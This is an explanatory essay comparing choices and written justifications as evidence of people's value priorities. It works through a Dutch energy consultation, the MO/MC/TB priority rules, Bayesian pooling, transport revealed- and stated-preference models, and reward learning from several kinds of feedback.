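Lotteries suit this test because the researcher knows exactly what each option offers, such as an 80% chance of $20, without needing a value-option matrix. People also receive real money, and the researcher can vary the amounts and probabilities one at a time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people leave useful information out of short written descriptions of their preferences, even when they have a financial reason to include it.

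However, a taste for risk is much narrower than a ranking of values. Participants in the lottery experiment did not have to weigh landscape against self-determination or consider effects on other people. They wrote instructions for future choices, whereas the residents wrote reasons for choices they had already made. The experiment also had 13 separate questions, while the residents faced one set of six options.

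The scoring method also affects which source seems more trustworthy. Ellis and Huang counted an agent as correct when it predicted a later choice, so a mistake that a person made both times counted as a preference. This is reasonable for testing predictions, but it favours choices as a source. The Dutch evaluation tended to favour justifications. Its two evaluators had read the residents' texts, and their judgements agreed more with Liscio and colleagues' justification-based rankings than with the choice-based ones. In each study, the source that did better resembled the standard used for scoring. Neither study asked participants which ranking of their values was right.

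### How the answer depends on the purpose

#### Predicting behaviour

To predict what people will choose, an analyst should usually start with past choices of the same kind and add text if it improves the predictions. The analyst can test this by holding back some choices and checking whether the text helps predict them. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether the choices serve the person's interests. If a municipality wants to know how many households will join an energy cooperative, records of who joined similar ones would probably be more useful than points or justifications from a consultation.

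#### Advising a person

An adviser who copied a client's past choices would also copy the client's mistakes. Suppose a man has stayed with an expensive electricity supplier for ten years because he never looked at the alternatives, but says he wants lower bills. His choice was passive, so an adviser should give more weight to what he says. If he had tried several suppliers and returned to the expensive one each time, his choices would be better evidence, and the adviser should ask what he liked about it.

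Choices between present and future are harder. Someone may decide in January to spend their savings on insulation in June, then spend the money on a holiday when June comes. Bernheim and Rangel write that some people would trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people only fully appreciate a reward when it is near. The pattern of choices cannot show which one to trust, but the person's own account of the decision might help.

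Ellis and Huang found that short instructions left out useful information and that people misjudged how well those instructions would work. So an adviser should check a client's stated priorities against a few concrete trade-offs before acting on them.

#### Justifying a public policy

A government that has to defend a policy needs reasons that citizens can recognise and dispute. In discussing policies that steer people without their noticing, *Be Happy* describes a democratic ideal of acting in conscious recognition of reasons. A council would fall short of this ideal if it told residents "your points imply that you value cooperation" when they had never thought about cooperation. Justifications are better evidence for defending a policy because residents wrote the reasons themselves. This concern for legitimacy is the strongest argument for the Delft researchers' approach.

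Legitimacy also depends on respecting what residents chose. If someone gave 60 points to the market and explained it badly, the council should still count 60 points for the market. The points are a better record than the texts of which options residents support, although the texts better explain why. Considering only written reasons would also ignore the 500 participants who gave none.

*Preferences as fairness judgments*, which discusses decisions about health spending, questions whether people have stable, complete rankings that a survey can measure, partly because forming such rankings takes so much mental effort. This doubt applies to both choices and justifications. If residents have no settled ranking of cooperation and self-determination, a council should not base a policy on an estimate of one.

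What an analyst should report about the example participant depends on the purpose. To predict how they would allocate points in a similar consultation, the analyst should use the 50 points they gave to the market and to becoming a national supplier. To explain why they support residents generating their own energy, the analyst should cite the self-determination they wrote about. Neither purpose requires claiming that the participant values cooperation more than self-determination.

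For the same person, some of the conditions below can be reasons to put more trust in choices, while others are reasons to put more trust in justifications, so an analyst should decide which conditions matter most for the purpose before looking at the rankings.

| Condition | Favours choices | Favours justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predicting similar choices, or counting support for options | Explaining support, or defending a policy with reasons people recognise |
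| How the person decided | From repeated experience of the results | By weighing reasons shortly before writing them down |
| Consequences | The person bears the cost of the choice | The choice is free or hypothetical |
| Influences on the choice | The options are familiar and easy to compare | Defaults, marketing or complexity may have affected the choice |
| Amount of evidence | Many choices with different trade-offs | One choice, with several detailed texts |
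| Link between options and values | Known and the same for everyone | Uncertain, or different from person to person |
| Ease of expression | The trade-off is hard to put into words | The person can readily name the reasons |
| Reasons to shade the truth | The writer wants to please or persuade the reader | The writer gains little by misreporting |
| Quality of the labels | Readers disagree about what the text expresses | Readers agree, or the writer has confirmed the labels |

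## Applying a fixed rule to each conflict

An analyst could weigh these conditions for one person, but could hardly do so for all 876 residents who wrote justifications. A priority rule instead settles every conflict the same way. Siebert and colleagues proposed three such rules, and Liscio and colleagues reused them. Because of Scheffler's argument, all three rules adjust the choice-based estimate to fit what the person wrote, never the reverse.

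### The three rules

The first rule, TB, uses justifications as tie breakers. It applies to each pair of tied values in a ranking. If the person mentions only one of the two values in their justifications, that value moves ahead. If they mention both or neither, the tie stays.

In an example from Liscio and colleagues, a resident divides the points as (30, 40, 10, 20, 0, 0). The scores are (100, 90, 80, 80, 70), so leadership and cooperation tie for third place. If the resident mentions cooperation but not leadership, cooperation takes third place alone. TB never reverses an order set by the choices. It also ignores how often people mention a value, so the tie would remain if a resident wrote about leadership three times and cooperation once.

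The second rule, MC, treats justifications ("motivations") as more relevant than choices. It applies when three things are true:

1. The ranking puts value *b* above value *a*.
2. The person mentions *a* when justifying option *o*.
3. The person does not mention *b* in any justification.

MC treats *b* as irrelevant to *o* for this person and changes that cell of their value-option matrix from one to zero. After checking every justification, it recalculates the scores with U = VO × C. The score for *b* then excludes the points the person gave to *o* but still includes those from other options.

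The third rule, MO, handles conflicts between a person's justifications for different options. If someone justifies o1 with leadership and o2 with self-determination, MO removes the links between self-determination and o1 and between leadership and o2, provided the starting matrix contains both.

### Why the order matters

Liscio and colleagues run the rules in the order MO, MC, TB. TB comes last because it changes only the ranking, while MO and MC recalculate the ranking from the matrix and would undo any tie-breaking TB had already done.

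They put MO before MC because that order consistently gave better results when they tried both. Siebert and colleagues had also put MO first, but wrote that they started with MC because the conflicts it addresses are more frequent.

The order can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. A resident gives 60 points to o1, citing leadership, and 40 to o2, citing self-determination. Both options have a one for every value, so all five values start with 100 points.

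| Step | Scores if MO runs first | Scores if MC runs first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (100, 100, 100, 100, 100) | (100, 100, 100, 100, 100) |
| First rule | (100, 100, 60, 100, 40) | (100, 100, 100, 100, 100) |
| Second rule | (0, 0, 60, 0, 40) | (100, 100, 60, 100, 40) |
| Ranking after TB | v3 ≻ v5 ≻ v1 ∼ v2 ∼ v4 | v1 ∼ v2 ∼ v4 ≻ v3 ≻ v5 |

MO subtracts points only from values the person mentioned, so by itself it can rank them below values the person never wrote about. Running MC afterwards can correct this. If MC runs first, it changes nothing because all the values are still tied, and MO then puts the resident's two stated values last.

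### The example participant

The example participant justified o2 with self-determination, the market option with leadership and o4 with landscape. No two of these justifications conflict in the way MO requires, so the first rule changes nothing.

MC changes a lot because cost and cooperation rank above all three mentioned values, but the participant wrote about neither. Cost therefore loses its links to o2, o3 and o4, which carried 70 points. Cooperation had no link to o4, so it loses only its links to o2 and o3, which carried 50 points. Both values keep the 30 points given to o1 and o6, which the participant did not explain.

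| Step | Scores for v1 to v5 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | (100, 70, 60, 80, 30) | v1 ≻ v4 ≻ v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v5 |
| After MO | (100, 70, 60, 80, 30) | v1 ≻ v4 ≻ v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v5 |
| After MC | (30, 70, 60, 30, 30) | v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v1 ∼ v4 ∼ v5 |
| After TB | Unchanged | v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v5 ≻ v1 ∼ v4 |

TB moves self-determination ahead of cost and cooperation because the participant mentioned it. The final ranking is 3 points from the justification-based ranking and 13 from the choice-based one. It keeps the justification-based split between mentioned and unmentioned values, and uses the choices only to order landscape, leadership and self-determination.

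#### The effect of a wrong label

This result depends heavily on the label for "Somebody has to take charge, and companies will", the text about the market option. Running the three rules with each of the four labels considered earlier gives these rankings:

| Label on the market text | Final ranking |
|---|---|
| Leadership | v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v5 ≻ v1 ∼ v4 |
| None | v2 ≻ v1 ∼ v4 ≻ v3 ≻ v5 |
| Leadership and cost | v1 ≻ v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v5 ≻ v4 |
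| Cost | v1 ≻ v2 ≻ v4 ≻ v3 ≻ v5 |

If a classifier mislabels the text as cost instead of leadership, the justification-based ranking moves by 8 points but the final ranking moves by 11, so in this case the rule for settling conflicts makes the mistake larger. This happens because one mention of cost protects all of its links, and cost keeps the 70 points that MC would otherwise have removed.

The label also determines whether cooperation or self-determination ranks higher, although the text mentions neither. This was the only reversal that seemed worth asking about. If the text counts as leadership, MC removes cooperation's link to the market option, and self-determination ranks higher. If it counts only as cost, no value ranks above cost, so MC keeps the link and cooperation stays ahead.

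If the text has no label, self-determination ranks last, below three values the participant never mentioned. MC is meant to give justifications priority over choices, but it does not guarantee this, because it can subtract points only on options that the participant justified with one of the listed values.

#### A discrepancy in the published method

These calculations follow MC's prose description. The printed pseudocode omits the third condition, that the person never mentions the higher-ranked value, so it also removes links from values the person did mention.

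With the correct label, the pseudocode gives the example participant scores of (30, 50, 40, 30, 30) after MC, and the same final ranking. With the cost label, it gives v1 ≻ v4 ≻ v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v5, which is the choice-based ranking. Anyone who reuses the method should check which version the code published by Liscio and colleagues implements.

### What deleting links cannot do

MO and MC only turn ones into zeros. According to Liscio and colleagues, the combined rules reduce the number of ones in a participant's matrix from 21 to 15.7 on average (standard deviation 3.7). The example participant loses five links, which is typical.

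This creates a problem for people with unusual reasons. Suppose that a resident gives 60 points to storage because neighbours could run the batteries together, which counts as cooperation, and 40 to large sites without explaining why. The starting matrix does not link cooperation to storage. MC removes storage's links to cost, landscape and self-determination, but does not add one to cooperation:

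| Stage | Scores for v1 to v5 |
|---|---|
| Choices only | (100, 100, 0, 0, 60) |
| After MC | (40, 40, 0, 0, 0) |
| If MC also added the missing link | (40, 40, 0, 60, 0) |

TB then raises cooperation above leadership and self-determination, so the final ranking is v1 ∼ v2 ≻ v4 ≻ v3 ∼ v5. Cooperation, the only value the resident wrote about, comes third, but it would have come first with the extra link. Of the annotators' 2,098 labels, 99 (5%) are for a value marked irrelevant to the option in the matrix, so this problem affects a minority of texts.

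The rules can also bias comparisons between residents, because they can't change the results of the 500 who wrote nothing. Those residents would keep all 21 links and their choice-based rankings, in which cost always comes first or ties for first. The rules can move cost down the ranking only for people who wrote something. A municipality that applied them to everyone might therefore conclude that people who explain their choices care less about money, when part of the difference came from the method. The same bias could distort a comparison between age groups if one group wrote more than the other.

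The rules also treat every conflict as an error in the matrix. This is the right correction for someone who supports the market option for reasons unrelated to cost. But if the person didn't mention cost because it seemed too obvious, MC deletes a correct link. If the person sincerely stated a value that did not drive the choice, MC hides the value-action gap by changing what the choice is taken to mean.

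Liscio and colleagues warn that deleting links could do more damage if the starting matrix had fewer links. They also say repeated consultations would need a different approach, because the latest round could accidentally override the results of earlier ones.

### Testing the rules against two judges

To evaluate the rules, the Delft researchers asked two people who knew the consultation and had some background in values to judge residents' priorities. The judges worked independently. For each resident, they read the points and justifications, then compared up to four pairs of values. They could say that one value mattered more, that the two mattered equally, or that they did not know. They did not see the estimated rankings or learn how the methods worked.

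The judges made 1,047 comparisons. They answered "I do not know" in 281 of them (27%), leaving 766, even though they had all the available evidence. The rules always produce an answer. On the 269 comparisons that both judges made, they agreed 122 times (45%), with a kappa of 0.247.

The main results use only those 122 comparisons. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation* (2024), the first version of the paper by Liscio and colleagues, shows how often each method gave the judges' answer:

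| Method | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Where both agreed | Matches out of 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO, MC and TB combined | 63% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 87 |
| Justifications only | 60% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 84 |
| MC only | 55% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 73 |
| TB only | 38.7% | 36.9% | 44.3% | 54 |
| Choices only | 23% | 29.4% | 27.0% | 33 |
| MO only | 21.3% | 27.6% | 22.1% | 27 |

The combined rules matched the judges 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Siebert and colleagues reported a ratio of 3.31 in the conference version, with the same numbers of judgements. The starting matrices in the two versions differ in one cell, which may explain some of the change.

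The combined rules matched only three more of the 122 answers than counting mentions in the justifications alone. Even if counting was never right where the combined rules were wrong, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as three to zero a quarter of the time. Liscio and colleagues say other data are needed to confirm the advantage. For now, the test gives little reason to use three rules and a matrix instead of counting mentions.

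TB by itself gained 21 matches over choices alone, more than a third of the 54 that the full combination gained, without overriding any order set by the choices. An analyst who is unsure which source to trust could start with TB, since it uses the text only where the points don't settle the order. MO did slightly worse than choices alone, as expected, because it lowers the values people mention.

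### What the judges' answers can establish

The judges read the same justifications that the methods used. If a resident wrote about landscape to persuade the council but cared mainly about cost, the judges and the justification-based ranking could both be wrong in the same way, and their agreement would count as a success. Liscio and colleagues say their goal is to match human intuition, which they hope will make feedback to participants more meaningful. That is a reasonable goal, but it is different from finding out what the residents valued.

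The researchers also chose the pairs at random from rankings on which the methods differed. This was efficient, because a pair that every method orders the same way doesn't help to tell them apart. But it means that 71.3% does not estimate how often the combined rules are right about residents in general. It also makes choices look worse than they would in a random sample of pairs. Guessing at random among the three substantive answers would match a judge a third of the time, more often than the choice-based ranking did.

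Limiting the main results to the 122 agreed answers favours cases in which the text was clear. The combined rules matched only 50.9% of all the second judge's answers, almost the same as counting mentions. The researchers also appear to have had no second set of judgements, so they probably used the same answers to choose the order of the rules and to evaluate the result. If so, the combined score is slightly too high. The test also used the annotators' labels, so anyone running a consultation with a classifier should expect more errors.

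Ellis and Huang scored predictions against people's own later choices instead of using human judges, and predictions from choices did slightly better than those from written prompts. A consultation could run a similar test by asking some residents to divide points among new options a few weeks later. If the combined rules predicted those points better than the choice-based ranking did, that would be evidence that the rules add something besides agreement with readers. The test would still need a matrix for the new options.

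### How the town's priorities change with the method

Liscio and colleagues compared the methods across the whole dataset by averaging each value's position in the individual rankings. In the table below, ≻ separates neighbouring values whose average positions differ significantly, and ≈ separates those whose positions do not.

| Method | Average ranking |
|---|---|
| Choices only | Cost ≻ landscape ≻ cooperation ≻ self-determination ≈ leadership |
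| Justifications only | Leadership ≻ cost ≈ landscape ≻ self-determination ≈ cooperation |
| TB only | Cost ≻ landscape ≻ cooperation ≻ self-determination ≻ leadership |
| MC only | Cost ≻ landscape ≻ self-determination ≻ leadership ≻ cooperation |
| MO only | Cost ≻ landscape ≻ cooperation ≻ self-determination ≈ leadership |
| MO, MC and TB combined | Cost ≈ landscape ≻ self-determination ≈ leadership ≈ cooperation |

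Leadership ranks first among residents' values if the council relies on their justifications and last if it relies on their choices. Under the combined rules it ranks fourth, though not significantly below self-determination or above cooperation. The council's conclusion about whether residents expect it to take charge therefore depends on which method it uses.

The combined rules and simple counting matched the judges almost equally often but put different values at the top, so the judges' answers do not show which average to report. The combined ranking also depends on details of the method. In the 2022 version by Siebert and colleagues, the average order under the combined rules was cost, landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. Self-determination has since moved from last to third.

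Cost stays near the top under every method that uses the matrix, partly because it starts with a link to every option and MC removes only some of those links. The treatment of ties also contributes, because a value tied for first place counts as first in the average, however many others share the position.

Liscio and colleagues also measured how many places the values moved from each person's choice-based ranking. TB and MO changed little, while MC and the combined rules changed much more. Liscio and colleagues suggest that these larger changes and the better match with the judges show that the estimates are tailored to individuals. The rankings did become more varied than a set in which cost ranks first for everyone. But some of that variety comes from how much people wrote, since MC can delete more links when there are more justifications.

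### Using the estimates to find groups

In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, other researchers (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) built on these rankings. They obtained the Delft estimates produced by the method that had best matched the judges, for all 876 residents who wrote justifications. With these estimates, they looked for groups of residents who could agree on a shared set of priorities, instead of imposing one consensus on the whole town.

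The method represents each resident by a set of weights for the five values and by their individual value-option matrix. It also gives them a tolerance, which limits how far a group's weights and matrix may be from their own. The groups then form step by step:

1. The algorithm connects residents whose weights and matrices are within each other's tolerances.
2. Each resident's estimate moves towards those of their connections, while a pull towards the original estimate limits the movement.
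3. The algorithm drops connections between estimates that have moved too far apart and adds new ones between those that have become close enough.
4. The process continues until everyone in a connected group has the same weights and matrix.

The pull is stronger for values that matter more to the person. For each value, the loss from accepting the group's weight is

[(group weight − own weight) / (1 − own weight)]²

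The penalty for a change of 0.1 is therefore four times as large for a value with a weight of 0.6 as for one with a weight of 0.2.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set the tolerances from the distances between pairs of residents, rather than asking residents how much they would concede. With the first quartile of these distances as the limit, the algorithm formed 45 groups, one of them large and many containing a single person. The median gave 8 groups, the third quartile gave 3, and the maximum gave 1. The researchers preferred the 8 groups because they fitted people nearly as well as the 45 and were easier to interpret.

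They then ranked the six policy options for each group with TOPSIS, a standard method that favours options close to an ideal one and far from the worst one:

| Group | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Residents do it | Few large sites |
| 2 | Market | Municipality leads, residents do it |
| 3 | National supplier | Municipality leads, residents do it, market, few large sites |
| 4 | Municipality leads, few large sites, storage, national supplier | Residents do it |
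| 5 | Municipality leads, residents do it | Market |
| 6 | Few large sites, storage | National supplier |
| 7 | Market | Municipality leads, few large sites, storage |
| 8 | National supplier | Residents do it |

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could use such groups to propose different policies in different areas, and that others could use them to target election campaigns. These uses would make errors in the original estimates more serious.

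All the residents started with the same value-option matrix, so their matrices differ only in the links that MO and MC deleted. This is one source of error, because two residents with the same values could end up in different groups if one explained five options and the other explained one. When the algorithm put everyone in one group, the average distance between two residents' matrices was 2.47. The distance is the square root of the number of cells that differ, so a typical pair differed in about six of the 30 cells.

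The agreements fit individuals better than a single consensus does, partly because a smaller group's agreement can more easily match its members' views. A stronger test would compare each group's ranking of the options with the points its members gave them. Becoming a national supplier ranks first or ties for first in three of the eight groups, although it received fewer than 5 of the 100 points on average. Those groups may be small and unusual, but if their members gave the option few points, the rules have produced estimates of people's values that no longer explain their choices.

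## Weighing both sources in one statistical model

The priority rules treat a justification the same way whether a careful reader or an error-prone classifier labelled it. A statistical model can instead infer the person's values from both the choices and the labelled texts, treating each as noisy evidence and weighting it by its reliability.

### The parts of the model

Let *w* be the weights a person gives to the values, *C* their choices and *T* the labels on their texts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives

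P(w | C, T) ∝ P(w) × P(C | w, β) × P(T | w, ε)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst calculates the right-hand side for every possible set of weights, then rescales the resulting numbers so that they add up to one. The rescaled numbers form the posterior, the probability of each set of weights given all the evidence.

| Term | What it describes | Where the numbers could come from |
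|---|---|---|
| Prior, P(w) | How likely each set of weights is before the analyst sees this person's answers | Earlier consultations, or equal probabilities |
| Choice likelihood, P(C \| w, β) | How likely someone with these weights is to make these choices | A choice model such as Bradley-Terry |
| Text likelihood, P(T \| w, ε) | How likely that person's texts are to receive these labels | How often people mention the values they rank highly, and how often the classifier errs |

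The noise parameter *β* controls how closely a person's choices follow their weights. When *β* is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, they nearly always pick the option that best serves their values. The other noise parameter, *ε*, represents how often the classifier misses labels or adds wrong ones.

The model does not escape the need for normative assumptions. It writes them down as likelihoods, where other people can see and dispute them.

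### An invented example

In this invented example, an analyst wants to know whether a resident ranks landscape above cost, and initially considers both orders equally likely. The resident's choices are three times as probable if cost ranks higher than if landscape does, so the odds for landscape become 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25.

The resident's justification mentions the landscape. People who rank landscape above cost mention it with probability 0.8, and others with probability 0.2, so a mention multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds become 4 to 3, and the probability that the resident ranks landscape above cost is 4/7, or 0.57.

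Now suppose that the analyst has only a classifier's label. The classifier catches 70% of mentions and wrongly adds the label to 15% of texts without one. A label can therefore arise in two ways:

- If landscape ranks higher: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.59
- If cost ranks higher: 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.26

The label multiplies the odds by only 0.59/0.26 ≈ 2.27, which isn't enough to outweigh the choices. The probability falls to 0.43, so cost is now the more likely of the two.

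| Evidence besides the choices | Probability that landscape ranks higher |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| A mention, read perfectly | 0.57 |
| A landscape label from the classifier | 0.43 |
| No landscape label from the classifier | 0.16 |
| No mention, read perfectly | 0.08 |

Most of the error comes from wrongly added labels. A classifier that caught every mention but also added a false label in 15% of cases without one would give a probability of 0.46. One that caught only 70% of mentions but never added a false label would give 0.57, the same as a perfect reader. For a label to make landscape more likely than not, the classifier would have to catch mentions at more than 11 times the rate at which it adds false labels.

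The conclusion also depends on the option. Landscape accounts for 69% of the labels on large-scale sites, so even people who care more about cost may mention it there. If they did so half the time, a mention identified without error would multiply the odds that the person cares more about landscape by only 1.6, giving a probability of 0.35.

Choices need the same care. Suppose that people who put cost first give each point to a cheap plan with probability 0.6, and people who put landscape first do so with probability 0.4. A resident splits 100 points 60 to 40 in favour of the cheap plan. If the analyst treated the points as 100 separate decisions, this mild preference would produce a likelihood ratio of about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the resident putting cost first. The likelihood should instead treat the split as one decision about how to divide the points.

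### How transport researchers pool two sources

Transport economists have two imperfect sources on what travellers want. On actual trips, which they call revealed preferences, people spend real time and money. But time and price often vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and nobody has travelled on a service that doesn't exist yet. Surveys about hypothetical trips, called stated preferences, avoid both problems, but people may not do what they say.

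Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, proposed estimating one model from both. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991), in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the idea to a rail operator that wanted to replace ordinary carriages with better ones. Only four of its 26 daily trains had the better carriages, and these were always full, so past trips could not show how many more people would use them. The model gives each travel option two utilities:

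- Actual trips: U = w·x + a + noise
- Survey answers: U = w·x + b + noise

Here *x* is a list of features such as time and cost, and *w* is the list of their weights, which are the same for both sources. The terms *a* and *b* each apply to only one source. For example, if people generally overstate how much they use trains, *b* accounts for that and the weights don't change.

#### The scale parameter

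One source may also be noisier than the other. A choice model can estimate weights only relative to the noise, so people who answer a survey carelessly seem to care less about everything. The scale parameter, *μ*, corrects for this. It is the standard deviation of the noise in actual trips divided by the standard deviation of the noise in survey answers, so a value below 1 means the survey is noisier.

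Suppose that actual trips give weights of −0.6 for time and −0.3 for cost, while a survey gives −0.3 and −0.15. Travellers trade time against cost at the same rate in both, so multiplying the trip weights by a *μ* of 0.5 gives the survey weights. If the survey gave −0.3 for both, no value of *μ* would work, because the rates would differ.

Survey answers are not always the noisier source. Morikawa and colleagues estimated *μ* at 1.33, not significantly different from 1. The method is still in use. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) applies it to GPS records and survey answers from 100 people.

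#### Testing whether the sources agree

The pooling test asks whether shared weights explain both sources well enough. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed in 1993 why researchers must allow for different noise before comparing weights. The analyst fits a model to each source separately and then one to both, and compares how well they fit:

LR = 2 × [(L₁ + L₂) − L_joint]

Each *L* is a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. Separate models always fit at least as well as a pooled one because they have more free parameters. If the weights were the same, LR would follow a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of parameters that pooling removes.

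Morikawa and colleagues do not report this test, but it can be run from their published figures. The log-likelihoods are −149.25 for actual trips, −271.18 for the survey and −427.59 for the joint model, which gives an LR of about 14.3. The separate models together have 13 parameters and the joint model has 10, so the test has three degrees of freedom, and an LR above 11.3 is significant at the 1% level. The test therefore rejects equal weights, but it is only approximate because it treats the answers as independent, and many people answered several survey questions.

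Actual trips imply that business travellers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour on the main part of the journey, while survey answers imply about 400. The joint model gives 560, which neither source supports by itself. The model also predicts that running 13 trains a day with the better carriages would raise rail trips by 5.4%. Data on actual trips alone could not have produced this forecast, but the forecast relies on weights that the test rejects.

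Other studies have found more agreement. In *Combining and Comparing Consumers' Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses*, Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2000) review studies that pooled sets of choices and report that most did not reject shared preferences once they had allowed for noise. Their own study of yoghurt is closer to a consultation, because the same Dutch consumers answered in two formats. The preferences estimated from ratings and from choices differed significantly but were very strongly correlated across people. A source can therefore be biased on average and still be very informative about how people differ.

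Pooling also doesn't always improve predictions. *The Use of Mixtures of Market and Experimental Choice Data* (Hensher, Louviere and Hansen, 2000) combined 95 contract awards by a New Zealand transport agency with hypothetical awards that 20 of its employees agreed on. The joint model predicted the actual winner 67.9% of the time, the same as a model of past awards alone. A model of the hypothetical awards alone was right 62.8% of the time.

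A consultation could run the pooling test by fitting one set of weights to residents' points, another to their labelled texts, and a third to both together. One resident provides too little data, so the test would have to cover many. Rejecting shared weights would show that the sources differ, but not which one is wrong. Even if the test did not reject them, individual residents' points and texts could still conflict in ways that cancel out across the town.

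#### Using statements without taking them literally

A newer method, from *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025), doesn't assume shared weights. It uses what people say to sort them into types, then estimates from actual choices how each type behaves. For example, one job-seeker may report a 90% chance of taking a job in every scenario, while another reports 90% only when the wage is high. Even if both exaggerate, their answers show that the second cares more about pay.

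The method assumes that the same hidden traits drive both the answers and the choices. In an American survey, people under 65 estimated their chance of working two years later if they were in good health and if they were in poor health, and a later wave recorded what happened. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual choices implied a smaller effect, and combining both sources gave estimates close to those from the choices alone. If researchers can't link the two datasets person by person, the method gives a range for the effect instead of one number.

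Residents' texts could play a similar role. Someone who writes warmly about self-determination may overstate how much it matters to them, but the text can still help predict how they differ from a neighbour who writes about prices.

### Learning reward functions from several kinds of evidence

Researchers who want robots to learn what people want face the same problem with demonstrations, corrections and spoken instructions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each as a choice that roughly maximises the person's reward function. To interpret a new kind of behaviour, an analyst specifies two things: the options the person could have chosen, and a grounding function, *ψ*, that maps each option to something the robot could do. The probability of choosing *c* is then

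P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where *r* is the reward function and the sum runs over all the options *c′*. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot learns that this person prefers stopping to whatever it was about to do.

What a person says is also a choice among things they could have said. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The meaning of a justification likewise depends on the other reasons the resident could have written. Justifications are harder to link to plans, though, because a reason such as "it keeps the countryside open" can fit more than one plan. The analyst has to model how likely people with given values are to give each reason.

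Jeon and colleagues also point out that people reveal something about their values by choosing which kind of feedback to give. In a consultation, a resident who explains one option at length and leaves four others blank may be showing which one matters to them.

They combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying the likelihoods, giving each its own *β*. This assumes the pieces are independent once the reward function is known. A resident who invents a reason to fit their choice breaks that assumption, because the reason then partly repeats the choice, so the model counts some of the same evidence twice.

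#### Setting the noise parameters

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating how accurately people choose does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option worth one unit of reward less than the alternative. The true reward function gives that mistake a probability of 27% if *β* is 1 but 0.7% if *β* is 5, so at the higher value a single mistake is strong evidence against the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a low *β*, and using a few tasks in which the researcher already knows the person's goal to estimate *β* separately for each kind of feedback.

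Cautiously setting a low *β* for choices is less safe when the two sources conflict, because the inferred values then depend mainly on the texts. To stay neutral, the analyst has to allow for error in both sources.

Later work extends the approach to more kinds of evidence. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six types of feedback. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to approximate the posterior from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, without weighting the sources by hand. Learning from several sources together worked better than learning from one, and the remaining uncertainty can help show where the sources disagree. But the researchers simulated the feedback, so they did not test the method on real people, who depart from the model.

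### When one source is wrong

Multiplying likelihoods works if each one correctly describes how its evidence arose. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give an example where one doesn't. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. She may mention toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Either way, at least one method of inferring her preferences gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

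Multiplying the likelihoods can hide a disagreement between the two sources. In an invented example, a resident's choices suggest that landscape has a weight of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their texts suggest 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.05. If both errors follow a normal distribution, the combined estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.035. That standard error is smaller than either source's, even though each source alone practically rules out a weight of 0.5. It would be the same if the two sources had agreed perfectly.

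An analyst can prevent this by allowing for a chance that a source is uninformative. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being unrelated to the person's values and so equally likely to point to any weight. The posterior then gives a 47% chance that the weight is near 0.2, a 47% chance that it is near 0.8, and about a 5% chance that both sources are uninformative. The estimate becomes less certain only when the sources conflict. If both had pointed to 0.5, the model would have given a 96% chance that both were informative, and the estimate would have stayed precise.

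#### What a cautious combination keeps

Krasheninnikov and colleagues start from two reward functions that may conflict, and look for a distribution that is wide enough to include the truth but narrow enough to act on. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random mixing proportion.
2. Simulate behaviour in that proportion from an agent that follows the first reward function and one that follows the second.
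3. Find a single reward function that would explain the mixed behaviour.

If both reward functions lead to the same behaviour in some respect, so does every function in the resulting distribution. Judged by the person's true reward function, following any function in the distribution is also guaranteed to do no worse than following the worse of the two originals.

That guarantee is modest, and the method can miss compromises. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest but has usually bought cheap ones:

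| Price | Duration | When it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours | A dollar matters nine times as much as an hour |
| $2 | 5 hours | A dollar and an hour matter equally |
| $6 | 2 hours | An hour matters twice as much as a dollar |
| $9 | 1 hour | An hour matters nine times as much as a dollar |

Her past choices suggest she wants the first flight and her words suggest she wants the last, but she could want either of the middle two. A good distribution would give all four some probability, and the assistant would check with her before booking. A variant of the method covers such trade-offs by also mixing the two reward functions feature by feature.

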